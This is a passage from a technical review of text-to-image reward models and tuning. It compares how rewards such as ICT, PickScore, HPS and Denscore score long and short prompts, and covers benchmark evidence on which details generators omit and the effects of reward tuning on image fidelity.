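ICT stands for "image-contained-text". In theory, it is the share of the text's information that the picture contains:

ICT(v, t) = I(v; t) / I(t)

The picture's total information no longer appears in the formula, so unrequested detail does not lower the score. Both cat pictures would score 3/3 = 1. This measure is close to an alignment score, and in principle it suits dense captions well.

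In practice, Ba and colleagues can't measure this share, so they construct training labels from CLIP. For the short prompt, the rich picture always gets a label of 1. The user's preferred picture gets

min(CLIP similarity / θ, 1),

where θ is a threshold above which the picture counts as fully matching. The rejected picture gets a label in the same way, but never a higher one than the preferred picture. With an invented threshold of 0.30, a similarity of 0.24 gives a label of 0.8, while 0.32 and 0.36 both give 1. The cap removes the penalty because detail that lowers the similarity from 0.36 to 0.32 no longer changes the label. Ba and colleagues then train a CLIP model to predict these labels, with a target of 0 for pictures paired with unrelated prompts.

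HP (High-Preference) is meant to distinguish between pictures that already match their prompts. It takes only the picture as input and learns to score the rich picture above the preferred one, and the preferred one above the rejected one, with a margin of 0.2 at each step. The combined reward multiplies ICT by HP, so a beautiful picture of the wrong subject should still score poorly.

The cap is a crude way to allow for extra detail, because a single threshold on similarity can't separate a complete picture with many extras from an incomplete one with none. By Ba and colleagues' formula, picture B would get full marks only if the threshold were 0.58 or lower. A lone cat on a blank background, which shows one of the three requested facts and nothing else, scores 1/√(3 × 1), which is also 0.58, so it would get full marks too, even without the windowsill.

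The labels for expanded prompts are even less exact. The rich picture again gets 1 automatically, and no step checks whether the dog in it is in a gym. Each of the other two pictures gets its short-prompt label multiplied by the similarity between the short and expanded prompts. If that similarity is 0.7, a label of 0.8 becomes 0.56. ICT thus learns not to lower scores for unrequested detail, but these labels don't train it to detect when a requested detail is missing, which matters more for dense captions. It still computes its score as a dot product, as CLIP does.

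### Four ways to combine the prompts

The paired experiment changes the text given to the generator, but the text used for scoring is chosen separately. Suppose the expanded prompt for the cat states eight facts: the original three, grey fur, a cushion, its red colour, rain on the window, and a mug. Picture A shows the original three and happens to show the grey fur, so it matches four of the eight. Picture B matches all but the mug, and also shows a curtain and a street lamp that neither prompt mentions. The table applies Ba and colleagues' formula to each combination.

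| Prompt for generating | Prompt for scoring | Requested facts shown | Score by the formula | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 3 of 3 | 0.77 | Pick-a-Pic, tuning on user prompts |
| Long | Short | 3 of 3 | 0.58 | Many prompt rewriters, probably the paired experiment |
| Long | Long | 7 of 8 | 0.82 | DOCCI, LongT2IBench, LPG-Bench |
| Short | Long | 4 of 8 | 0.63 | Denscore's new captions, some ICT labels |

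Picture A scores higher than picture B with the short prompt, but lower with the long one. So even if the formula were exact, the paradox would result from scoring pictures against a text that leaves out details the generator was asked to draw. It wouldn't show that rewards penalize details that are in the scoring text.

The right text to score against depends on who asked for the mug. If a person typed only the short prompt and software added the mug, leaving it out of the image isn't a mistake, and the short prompt is the better test. If the person wrote the whole description, scoring against a short version that omits the mug misses the mistake. For dense captions such as DOCCI's, the long text is therefore the right one, despite the problems with truncation and averaging described earlier.

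The 0.77 in the first row and the 0.82 in the third are scores against different texts, so they don't show that the longer prompt produced a better picture.

### What prompt rewriters optimise

The text used to generate an image and the text used to score it differ most often because the user's prompt was rewritten before generation. The safest arrangement is to generate from the rewrite and score against the user's own words. *PromptEnhancer* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), from Tencent, does this. Its rewriter produces eight longer versions of each user prompt, HunyuanImage 2.1 makes an image from each, and a reward model scores every image against the original prompt. The rewriter can add any detail that helps, but it is not rewarded for replacing the request with an easier one.

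Accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points on average across 24 kinds of requirement, and by 15.0 points for counting, which the untrained rewriters in *RePrompt* had made worse. However, the reward model was trained on pictures paired with rewritten prompts but then scored pictures against user prompts. This is the reverse of the shift that PickScore undergoes on dense captions.

*Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) also scores the picture against the initial prompt, with a cap similar to ICT's. Its term for relevance is

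min(20 × CLIP similarity − 5.6, 0),

which reaches zero at a similarity of 0.28. A picture at 0.25 gets a penalty of 0.6, while pictures at 0.326 and 0.340, the two averages for SD3.5-Turbo in the paired experiment, get none. A separate aesthetic term then rewards improvements in appearance. Like ICT, this formula tolerates extras and small omissions alike.

In *RePrompt*, the total reward depends on the image, the user's prompt and the rewrite, but the formula for the ImageReward component doesn't specify which text ImageReward receives. The choice would matter because the method encourages rewrites of 15 to 77 tokens, and ImageReward's standard limit would cut off more than half of a 77-token rewrite.

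*PromptRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a rewriter and a generator together. Its published algorithm scores each picture against the prompt that produced it, which for most pictures is the rewrite. With a reward such as PickScore, a rewriter that drops the windowsill also removes it from the text used for scoring, so the picture isn't penalized for leaving it out. Two of the eight pictures in each group come from the original prompt, but they are scored against a different text from the others, so comparing the scores doesn't reliably prevent this.

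The same paper has a result that seems to contradict the paradox. When a language model rewrote the prompts for Stable Diffusion 3, before any tuning, average PickScore rose from 22.30 to 22.34 and HPS from 26.95 to 27.67. The results table doesn't show whether the images were scored against the original prompts or the rewrites. If they were scored against the rewrites, as in training, the two findings are compatible, because the added details were part of the request. If they were scored against the original prompts, the paradox depends on how the prompts are rewritten, and the small drops in PickScore that Ba and colleagues found may not generalise.

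Rewriters also adapt to the particular reward they are given. *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (2025) reports that prompts optimised for one user's simulated taste raised that user's reward more than competing methods did, but did not outperform them on the rewards of nine other users. *PRISM* (2026) trains its rewriter on separate scores for meaning, aesthetics and preference. These can show when a rewrite makes the image more appealing but less faithful to the request, but the method combines them into a single number, so a large enough gain in appeal could still outweigh a missing detail.

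## What generators leave out as prompts change

Image generators leave details out of long prompts even without reward tuning. If a tuned generator omits a detail, such as the slogan on a barber shop, the omission is evidence about the effect of tuning only if we know how often the untuned generator omits it.

### Which details go missing

In the human annotations that Yang and colleagues collected for LongT2IBench, the average alignment score falls gradually from the shortest prompts (30–50 words) to the longest (over 110). Relations, such as a mug standing on a table, fail more often than entities or attributes.

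Part of this difference comes from the counting rule, because a relation fails if either of its entities is missing. Suppose a generator draws each entity 90% of the time and, when the entities are there, gets attributes and relations right equally often, also 90% of the time. An attribute then passes in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, but a relation passes in only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73%.

On longer prompts, generators also do worst at positioning. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling*, wrote 1,000 prompts of 250–450 words and had a vision-language model answer yes-or-no questions about the pictures. All four generators they tested scored lowest on spatial details. Qwen-Image, the best of them, scored 94.6 on content, 87.3 on style and 77.8 on spatial details.

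A score of 94.6 suggests that hardly any content is missing, but a stricter benchmark gives a very different picture. The prompts in *DetailMaster* (2025) average 285 tokens, and its checks cover the individual "characters" in a prompt, which include objects and animals as well as people. Huang, Lin and Du (2026), in *Long-Text-to-Image Generation via Compositional Prompt Decomposition*, report these percentages:

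| Generator | Characters present | Characters in the right place | Spatial relations | Background | Lighting | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 19.1 | 8.7 | 7.2 | 24.5 | 69.3 | 84.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 39.0 | 31.9 | 39.4 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 95.3 |
| FLUX Dev | 42.0 | 38.2 | 44.9 | 95.7 | 96.9 | 95.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 40.5 | 40.1 | 47.0 | 92.0 | 96.9 | 91.5 |

The three newer generators nearly always get the background, lighting and style right, but they leave out more than half of the characters. Lighting and style apply to the whole picture, so a generator can get them right no matter which objects it leaves out.

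Generators also seem to get most attributes right. Even Stable Diffusion 1.5 gets 84.4% of object attributes right, although it draws fewer than one character in five. The benchmark must therefore check attributes only for characters that appear, so this figure excludes attributes lost when a character is missing.

Qwen-Image scores 94.6 on one benchmark and 40.5 on the other mostly because their questions differ. Ruan and colleagues use two to four questions each for content, space and style, and the correct answer is always yes. A few questions about a 300-word prompt will mostly cover its main subjects, which raises the score, and a judge that tends to answer yes raises it further. The share of a long prompt that a generator follows is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many details were checked.

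### The same request at two lengths

LongT2IBench compares different requests at different lengths. In *TIIF-Bench*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead wrote a short and a long version of every request. They combined objects, attributes and relations from ten pools of concepts into short prompts, then paraphrased and elaborated on each one to make it longer. One short prompt describes a cup to the left of a pig. In the 57-word long version, the pig is a "silent and innocent observer" and the cup is "ceramic or maybe porcelain".

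One checklist covers both versions, so the score depends only on what the short prompt requests. Wei and colleagues trained a vision-language model to answer the checklist questions, and its answers matched human answers on 91% of 560 test questions. A separate score for written text compares the letters in the picture with the requested words.

The table gives scores for short prompts, then long ones. Reasoning covers counting, comparison and negation. Designer prompts are 100 complex requests modelled on professional work.

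| Generator | Overall | Attributes | Relations | Reasoning | Style | Written text | Designer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 93.1 → 93.3 | 90.7 → 91.0 | 94.0 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.5 | 96.7 → 97.0 | 84 → 85 | 95.2 → 95.5 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 86.1 → 87.6 | 92.4 → 86.3 | 83.7 → 86.0 | 95.4 → 98.7 | 91.2 → 92.2 | 79 → 81 | 90.8 → 92.5 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 87.2 → 87.3 | 87.3 → 87.1 | 90.0 → 90.1 | 82.5 → 81.9 | 100 → 99.5 | 71 → 73 | 91.3 → 90.9 |
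| Qwen-Image | 87.0 → 87.5 | 87.3 → 88.0 | 90.2 → 90.8 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 96.7 → 97.2 | 79 → 81 | 89.9 → 90.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 69.5 → 68.5 | 79.2 → 78.4 | 80.7 → 84.9 | 72.2 → 80.6 | 74.6 → 62.4 | 55 → 43 | 66.0 → 65.6 |
| Midjourney v7 | 67.7 → 62.7 | 78.9 → 81.3 | 83.5 → 75.8 | 73.9 → 68.4 | 84.6 → 78.7 | 42 → 26 | 70.3 → 62.7 |

Scores hardly change for the four strongest generators, except for one large drop in attributes for GPT-Image-1. Their written-text scores rise by one or two points. The two weaker generators lose 12 and 16 points on written text and also lose points on style. Stable Diffusion 3.5 improves on relations and reasoning, while Midjourney gets worse on both.

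Wei and colleagues suggest that the weaker generators have trouble picking out the words meant to appear in the image from the rest of a long description. They explain style similarly: Stable Diffusion 3.5 probably learned styles from short labels, which have less effect in the middle of a paragraph. PixArt-α, an older generator, handles labels such as "Ghibli" poorly, but its style score rises from 51.1 to 75.4 with long prompts, presumably because they also describe what the style looks like.

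These flat scores don't contradict the omissions reported in DetailMaster. A strong generator puts the cup to the left of the pig in both cases, but the checklist doesn't cover whether the cup is ceramic. TIIF-Bench thus measures whether a generator still draws the core of a request when the prompt gets longer, but not whether it also draws the added details, which is the main difficulty with a dense caption.

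*UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does test the details added to longer prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro expands each of the benchmark's 600 prompts, then removes test points that no longer apply and adds up to five new ones. Most generators score higher on the long English prompts than on the short ones. Qwen-Image rises from 78.4 to 83.9 and FLUX.2 dev from 84.8 to 90.3, while the top scorer, GPT-4o-1.5, stays about level (95.8 and 95.4).

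The rise could mean that the new test points are easier. To check, Wang and colleagues compared only test points with the same description in both versions. In English, generators still scored higher with the long prompts, by 5.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 8.6). In Chinese, the difference was 0.9 points, and the interval included zero. Only 67 of the 1,814 English short-prompt test points qualified, and they may not be typical. Even so, the comparison gives no sign that adding text makes generators leave out what the short prompt asked for.

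Another analysis in the same paper gives the opposite result. When Wang and colleagues sorted all prompts into five groups by length, the pass rate fell steadily from 78.2% for the shortest group (14 tokens on average) to 61.8% for the longest (131 tokens). This is hard to reconcile with their averages by prompt version, where long prompts pass more often than short ones in both languages (77.5% against 71.5% in English). Both can be true only if many of the "short" prompts are longer than many of the "long" ones, which seems unlikely, so the decline is weak evidence that longer prompts fail more often.

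Their results by skill are more consistent. Averaged over both languages and lengths, the ten strongest generators in this analysis score 97.7% on style and about 90% on attributes, layout and relationships, but only 74.4% on logical reasoning and 67.3% on written text.

### Number of words or number of facts

When a generator does score lower on the long version of a prompt than on the short one, as Midjourney does, length may not be the cause. In *Imag-Eval*, Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque (2026) examined more than 2,000 prompts from TIIF-Bench and found that in over 90% of the pairs they analysed, the long version added content as well as words. The long prompt about the cup and the pig, for example, also specifies a material.

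Their count is on the high side because it includes additions about atmosphere, and a picture can't get "gentle stillness" wrong in the way it can get a material wrong. But the objection doesn't depend on the exact share. When a prompt also asks for porcelain and a mood, a generator may place the cup less accurately because it has more to draw, rather than because the prompt is longer.

Imag-Eval varies the amount to draw directly. Its 1,140 prompts combine up to six skills, such as counting, colour, size and position, and contain up to two objects at the easy level, three at the medium level and five at the hard level. Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque define the "compositional load" of a prompt as

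load = objects + emotions + written texts + colours + sizes + positions,

where colours, sizes and positions count once for every object they apply to. "Two blue cups and a pig" has a load of five: three objects, plus the colour of each cup. Placing them "in the gentle stillness of the afternoon" would add seven words but no load.

Fourteen annotators checked pictures from six generators, including Gemini 3.1 Flash and Z-Image Turbo. Harder prompts contain more facts but also tend to be longer, so Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque selected about 100 prompts per difficulty level, each with 50 to 77 tokens. The three groups average 65, 63 and 67 tokens and have similar grammar, yet accuracy on most skills still fell from easy to hard.

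They also ran a regression with both length and load as predictors. The coefficients give the change in accuracy, in standard deviations, for an increase of one standard deviation in each predictor:

| Skill | Length | Load |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | +0.02 | −0.36 |
| Position | +0.03 | −0.19 |
| Size | +0.04 | −0.19 |
| Colour | −0.01 | −0.13 |
| Emotion | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Complete, coherent objects | +0.07 | +0.02 |

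Prompt length has no clear effect on how well generators handle counting, position, size or colour. They handle emotion worse as length increases, but not as load increases. Errors in written text increase with both, and somewhat more with load.

The regression is less decisive than it looks in the table. Its variance inflation factor for counting is 3.52, which implies a correlation of about 0.85 between length and load, so there is little independent variation for separating their effects. The subset of prompts with equal length is better evidence, but those prompts have at most 77 tokens, about half of an average DOCCI description, and each generator made only one picture per prompt. The annotators could also see from the file names which generator had made each picture.

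If the result extends to dense captions, much of their difficulty comes from the number of facts in them, about 49, and would remain if the same facts took fewer words. Evidence from longer prompts suggests that length also matters once a prompt is longer than those the generator saw in training.

### Prompts longer than the training captions

Huang and colleagues sorted the DetailMaster prompts into five length bands, from under 200 tokens to over 500, and tested several generators based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Liu and colleagues had trained one of these with LongAlign on long captions, most of them under 300 tokens. This model did well on prompts of up to 300 tokens, but its performance then fell sharply, by up to 30% on prompts above 500. CLIP's 77-token limit is unlikely to explain the drop, because LongAlign encodes a prompt sentence by sentence.

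In one example, Huang and colleagues rewrote a paragraph describing a black motorcycle facing a lawn beside a grey house, with a grey car to its left. They wrote it at seven lengths, from 200–250 tokens to more than 500, adding details each time. As the prompt grew, the house and yard gradually disappeared from LongAlign's images, even though the prompt still included them.

This is a single example, and the number of details rises with prompt length. LongAlign's generator had also been through reward tuning, so its decline isn't a pure baseline. Huang and colleagues blame the length of the training captions, and their method provides some support. It is called PRISM, like the unrelated prompt rewriter in the previous section, and it learns to split the encoded prompt into a few components, four in the main version for Stable Diffusion 1.5. At each denoising step, the generator predicts the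 noise separately for each component, and PRISM adds up the predictions. Each component is then closer to the short prompts the generator was trained on.

PRISM used the same training data as LongAlign, but its scores stayed stable across all five bands. On prompts above 500 tokens, it outperformed the other methods by 7.4% on average.

When Huang and colleagues split the text into one component per sentence, only 14.0% of characters were present, compared with 29.0% when their method used a single component. A sentence such as "It is parked on the left" is of little use without the one before it. The learned split raised the share of characters present only from 29.0% to 29.5%, but it improved background, lighting and style from 78.9% to 85.3%. Applied to Qwen-Image, the method increased the share of characters present from 40.5% to 46.8%, so more than half were still missing.

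*DetailMaster* also lists short training captions among the suspected causes of omission. Captions in two common training datasets average only 10.5 and 20.2 tokens. Others include text encoders that attach attributes to the wrong object, and "detail overload", in which a generator drops or distorts features when a prompt gives too many details about one subject. In a controlled comparison, *DetailMaster* found that good results required both a higher limit on prompt length and training on long prompts.

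Preference rewards don't track these omissions well. In Huang and colleagues' results, the PRISM version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has an average PickScore of 24.50, and FLUX Dev has 21.89. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference would give the PRISM model's picture a 93% chance of being preferred, although the PRISM model draws 28.2% of the characters and FLUX Dev draws 42.0%. The scores may not be strictly comparable because the two generators come from separate comparisons.

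HPSv3 shows a similar mismatch. It gives Stable Diffusion 3.5 an average score of 13.39 and Qwen-Image 8.56, even though Qwen-Image draws slightly more of the characters and gets more of the spatial relations right (47.0% against 39.4%). A short text limit is an unlikely cause, because HPSv3 uses a large multimodal model. Its scores may correctly predict which pictures people would like better, but a developer who relied on them to choose between these two generators would pick the one with less complete images.

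### Prompts shorter than the training captions

Generators trained on long captions can also struggle with short prompts. For *i1*, an image generator with fully open training data, Zeng and colleagues trained test models on the same images with different mixtures of long and one-sentence captions. They measured performance on GenEval, which uses short prompts and scores models from 0 to 1. They tested the original prompts, the same prompts repeated several times, and paragraph-length expansions written by a small language model, Qwen3-4B.

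| Long captions in training | Original prompt | Repeated 4 times | Repeated 12 times | Repeated 20 times | Rewritten as a paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

The model trained only on long captions scores 0.17 on the original prompts. Repeating the same few words twelve times raises its score to 0.49, although the repetition adds no information. The model can evidently draw what the prompts describe, but it doesn't respond properly to such short text.

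Repetition also provides a test that Imag-Eval lacks, because it changes the length without changing the facts. The model trained only on short captions falls from 0.55 with four repetitions to 0.24 with twenty, so length alone can seriously hurt performance when it goes far beyond the training captions. Text repeated twenty times is unusual in other ways too, but the model trained with 20% long captions falls only from 0.54 to 0.50. The drop therefore depends on the training captions and isn't inherent in long prompts.

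Rewriting works better than repetition for every mixture of training captions. It also gives the models trained mostly on long captions the highest scores in the table, which is why the final *i1* generator is trained only on long captions and used with a rewriter. The rewriter is instructed to keep every item in the original prompt. The benefit depends on the generator, since the rewrites in *RePrompt* lowered counting scores for generators that already handled short prompts.

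### Longer prompts, less varied pictures

Ruan and colleagues studied another effect of long prompts, a loss of variety. For each prompt, they generated six pictures from different starting noise and computed the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of clearly different pictures in the set. The score ranges from 1 for six identical pictures to 6 for six with nothing in common.

Every generator's Vendi score, a measure of variety, fell when the prompt grew from the first sentence of each long prompt to the first three, and fell again with the full text. With full prompts, the score was between 1.3 and 1.9 when measured with the image encoder DINOv3. Qwen-Image, which followed the prompts best, had the lowest variety, so its six pictures counted as little more than one distinct picture.

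Some loss of variety is unavoidable and even desirable. A prompt that specifies a red coat rules out pictures with blue coats, and Ruan and colleagues show mathematically that additional information cannot increase uncertainty about the picture. But the pictures also became more alike in ways the prompt didn't specify. In one example, hairstyles and backgrounds became more similar after details such as soft daylight and a shimmering silk gown were added to the prompt. The generator may associate these details with one typical scene, such as a fashion photograph.

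Ruan and colleagues' remedy, PromptMoG, makes small random changes to the encoded prompt before generation. For the generator FLUX.1 Krea, it modestly increased variety (the Vendi score rose from 1.71 to 1.86) and slightly reduced how well images followed the prompt (the average score fell from 83.9 to 82.3).

When the pictures generated from a prompt vary little, keeping only the one with the highest reward is less likely to correct an omission. If six pictures of the Chevrolet are nearly the same, they probably all lack the same brick, and there would be no better picture to keep even if the reward model detected the omission.

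## What reward tuning does to long-prompt images

If all six pictures of the Chevrolet lack the brick, choosing among them doesn't help, and a developer has to change the generator, for example by reward tuning. For long prompts, the tuning prompts matter as well as the reward. Tuning on dense captions relies on scores for text that most reward models handle poorly. Most published experiments tune on short user prompts, which get more reliable scores, but the improvement may not carry over to paragraph-length prompts.

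### Tuning by gradient and by reinforcement learning

Most reward models are neural networks, so gradient tuning can calculate how the score would change with each pixel and, from that, with each parameter of the generator. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the score. Tracing this calculation back through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, so some methods trace only the last few steps. Others, such as DRTune, trace steps spread evenly across the whole process and ignore some of the connections between them.

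Reinforcement learning needs only the reward model's score. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the generator makes a group of pictures from one prompt, and each picture gets an advantage, A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation, where r is its reward. Training makes the denoising steps that produced above-average pictures more likely and those that produced below-average pictures less likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from 2025, apply this method to flow models, a newer type of generator related to diffusion models. A flow model's steps are normally deterministic, so Flow-GRPO adds randomness to produce different steps for training to compare.

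Neither method requires scores to be comparable between prompts. Adding the same amount to every score for one prompt changes neither the gradient nor the advantages.

However, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify tiny differences between scores. Scores of 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283 become advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if the gaps were a hundred times larger. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage" and argue that it drives the generator to exploit flaws in the reward model.

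The penalty controls how much an error in the reward matters. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, derive the result that such tuning aims for:

tuned probability ∝ original probability × exp(r / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. In the earlier toy calculation, a picture that lacked one of 49 details but was slightly more attractive scored 0.80 points above the complete picture. With a β of 1, tuning would make the incomplete picture 2.2 times as likely as before, relative to the complete one. With a β of 0.1, the factor would be about 3,000. For a prompt with three details, the complete picture scored higher, so the same tuning would favour it just as strongly. A reward model that slightly undervalues details in long captions could therefore produce a generator that nearly always omits some of them, if the tuning uses long captions.

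### LongAlign: captions first, then the reward

LongAlign, by Liu and colleagues, is the most complete experiment on tuning with long captions. It started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose CLIP text encoder has the usual 77-token limit. The team encoded each sentence separately, removed the end markers from the encodings, and joined the results. They also added T5, a text encoder that accepts longer input, because the two encoders together worked better than either alone.

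The first stage was supervised training on about 2 million images. Roughly half came from JourneyDB, a collection of Midjourney pictures, and the rest from COCO and other image collections. Two vision-language models, LLaVA-Next and ShareCaptioner, wrote new long captions for all of them. Training took 30,000 steps, or about 12 hours on six GPUs. The generator improved and then levelled off, so Liu and colleagues tuned it for up to 4,000 more steps using gradients from Denscore, their reward model that averages scores over sentences.

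The gradient shows why a reward that works for ranking pictures can still be a poor target for tuning. With I as the image vector and T⊥ + ηV as the text vector, split into its prompt-specific and common parts, the change in the score with the generator's parameters θ is

∂(I · T)/∂θ = (T⊥ + ηV) · ∂I/∂θ

V is the same for every prompt, so its effects add up over many prompts, while the effects of T⊥ partly cancel because it points in a different direction for each one. The generator can therefore raise its average score by making every picture look a little more like those that score high on V, regardless of the prompt.

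Liu and colleagues therefore multiplied the common part by a weight ω:

(T⊥ + ωηV) · ∂I/∂θ

Long captions may make the problem worse. By the earlier calculation, the common part is about 0.75 times as long as the specific part for a single sentence, and up to twice as long for an average of seven sentences. Weighting the common part by 0.3 lowers these ratios to about 0.23 and 0.6.

With ω = 1, which is ordinary reward tuning, the images converged on similar patterns regardless of the prompt. With ω = 0, image quality was poor, presumably because the reward did not encourage attractive images. A weight of 0.3 gave the best balance. In the longer runs, it was also the only one of the three weights that improved Denscore both with and without its common part while keeping image statistics fairly stable. Liu and colleagues ran these tests in a faster setup with only the CLIP encoder and warn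 that the best weight can vary with the generator and training method.

Reweighting also improved sample images from generators tuned on PickScore and HPSv2. This suggests that the convergence isn't limited to Denscore, although the team compared the images for those two rewards only by eye.

### Before and after tuning on Denscore

The next table shows the generator's scores across both stages. FID measures the distance between the statistics of generated images and those of a reference set, here 5,000 held-out images, and lower is better. Denscore was the training reward, and VQAScore was not used in training.

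| Stage | FID | Denscore | Denscore without common part | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 24.96 | 20.29 | 29.20 | 84.57 |
| After supervised training | 20.09 | 21.72 | 31.29 | 86.18 |
| After 1,250 steps of reward tuning | 19.63 | 22.74 | 32.83 | 87.11 |
| After 3,750 steps of reward tuning | 24.28 | 23.79 | 35.26 | 87.24 |

Supervised training accounted for 60% of the total gain in VQAScore, and the first 1,250 steps of reward tuning for another 35%. The last 2,500 steps added only 0.13 points to VQAScore, while Denscore kept rising and FID worsened from 19.63 to 24.28, almost back to its starting value. This looks like reward overoptimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. It happened even with the reduced weight on the common part.

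FID alone isn't conclusive, because it would also rise if the generator's pictures became more attractive than the reference set, and people might like those pictures. But VQAScore supports the same conclusion for text match, since it barely improved after the first 1,250 steps.

Liu and colleagues also measured VQAScore at five prompt lengths. They made the prompts of up to 240 tokens by cutting long captions off at the end of a sentence, and used GPT-4o to write the prompts of about 500 tokens.

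| Prompt length in tokens | Original | After supervised training | After 3,750 steps of reward tuning | Gain from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 88.32 | 90.71 | 92.52 | 1.81 |
| 60 | 84.54 | 87.90 | 89.29 | 1.39 |
| 120 | 83.63 | 85.88 | 87.49 | 1.61 |
| 240 | 84.69 | 86.27 | 87.45 | 1.18 |
| 500 | 81.14 | 84.34 | 87.24 | 2.90 |

Tuning with the reward helped at every prompt length, and by this measure tuning on long captions did not worsen results on short ones. The gain was largest at 500 tokens, but length may not be the reason, because those prompts had a different author.

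VQAScore is probably too coarse to count the objects an image leaves out of a paragraph-long prompt. The tuned generator's score fell by only 0.2 points as prompts grew from 240 to 500 tokens, a range in which Huang and colleagues found a sharp drop when they checked individual details.

Tuning a generator with Denscore could raise its Denscore without making its images match the text better, so Liu and colleagues also showed GPT-4o pairs of images for 1,000 prompts and asked which was more consistent with the text. GPT-4o chose the tuned generator 668 times and the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 195 times, and the rest were presumably ties. For SDXL, a stronger generator tuned the same way, it chose the tuned version 416 times and the original 268 times. Excluding ties, the tuned versions won 77% and 61% of the comparisons. SDXL's VQAScore rose by just 0.41 points, and its FID got worse,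 from 21.18 to 23.88.

GPT-4o's choices are better evidence than Denscore, but GPT-4o compared the original generator with one that had gone through both supervised training and reward tuning, so the supervised training may have produced much of the advantage. It may also have produced much of LongAlign's lead on DPG-Bench, a benchmark of dense prompts, where LongAlign scored 77.58 and beat the other generators compared. LongAlign shows that a reward designed for long text can improve automatic measures of text match, at least early in tuning. It doesn't show that people would notice the improvement, because no people rated the pictures.

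### What PickScore tuning did to colours

Developers usually tune with PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward on short prompts. Ba and colleagues tuned SD3.5-Turbo this way, using 32,000 prompts, 3,000 training steps and one reward at a time. They then tested the results on GenEval, which includes colour attribution, the task of giving two objects the right colours without swapping them.

| Generator | Average | Two objects | Counting | Colours | Position | Colour attribution |
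|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-Turbo, untuned | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Tuned on ImageReward | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Tuned on HPSv2 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Tuned on PickScore | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Tuned on ICT | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Tuned on CLIP | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

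Tuning on PickScore lowered the GenEval score for colour from 0.80 to 0.74 and for colour attribution from 0.55 to 0.48. Tuning on ImageReward left the colour score unchanged and slightly raised the colour attribution score. GenEval has about 100 prompts for each of these skills and normally uses four pictures per prompt, so each of the two drops is about twice its standard error. Either drop alone would be borderline evidence, but both scores fell, and Ba and colleagues also saw distorted colours and styles in sample pictures. The changes in counting and position are too small to interpret.

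Tuning on plain CLIP ruined the generator. This fits Liu and colleagues' analysis that preference training never shaped CLIP's common direction, so tuning pushes images in a direction that doesn't correspond to any particular quality.

Other reward models wouldn't have revealed the problem with PickScore, and a developer who used ImageReward as an independent check would have judged the tuning a clear success. On a separate set of short prompts, the generator tuned on PickScore averaged 1.106 on ImageReward, up from 0.955 and higher than the 1.056 of the generator tuned on ImageReward itself. It also had the highest aesthetic score of all the tuned generators, though its CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.332.

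The aesthetic score also contradicts part of Ba and colleagues' argument. They expected existing rewards to push strong generators towards sparse, plain pictures, but in their own comparison PickScore added detail while reducing colour accuracy.

PickScore's data doesn't inevitably cause the loss of colour accuracy. In *ToPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned SDXL directly on the choices in Pick-a-Pic v2, without a reward model, and gave more weight to the parts of the picture related to words in the prompt. SDXL's GenEval colour score rose from 0.87 to 0.91. With Diffusion-DPO, an older method that weights all parts of the picture equally, the score changed little, from 0.872 to 0.864.

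All these test prompts are short, so the results don't show what PickScore tuning would do to a dense caption. DOCCI descriptions mention colour 5.3 times on average, which would give a generator that handles colours less reliably more chances to make mistakes. If errors are independent, lowering the accuracy on each colour from 80% to 74% lowers the chance of getting all five colours in a caption right from 33% to 22%.

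### The human study of tuned generators

Ba and colleagues also asked ten annotators to compare pictures for 300 prompts from PartiPrompts, a general set of test prompts. They judged both how well each picture expressed the prompt and how attractive it was.

| Tuned on | Win rate against the untuned generator | Win rate against the generator tuned on PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| ICT | 56.2% | – |
| HP | 70.9% | 61.7% |
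| ICT × HP | 67.3% | 71.4% |

HP, which ignores the prompt, did better against the untuned generator than ICT did. This suggests visual appeal influenced the choices more than text match did, but the study reports only one combined judgement, so it can't separate the two.

The study doesn't compare the PickScore generator directly with the untuned one. The Bradley–Terry formula gives two estimates of how often people would prefer the PickScore generator, 60% from the results for HP and 45% from those for ICT × HP. It is therefore unclear whether people preferred the images after PickScore tuning, even on these prompts.

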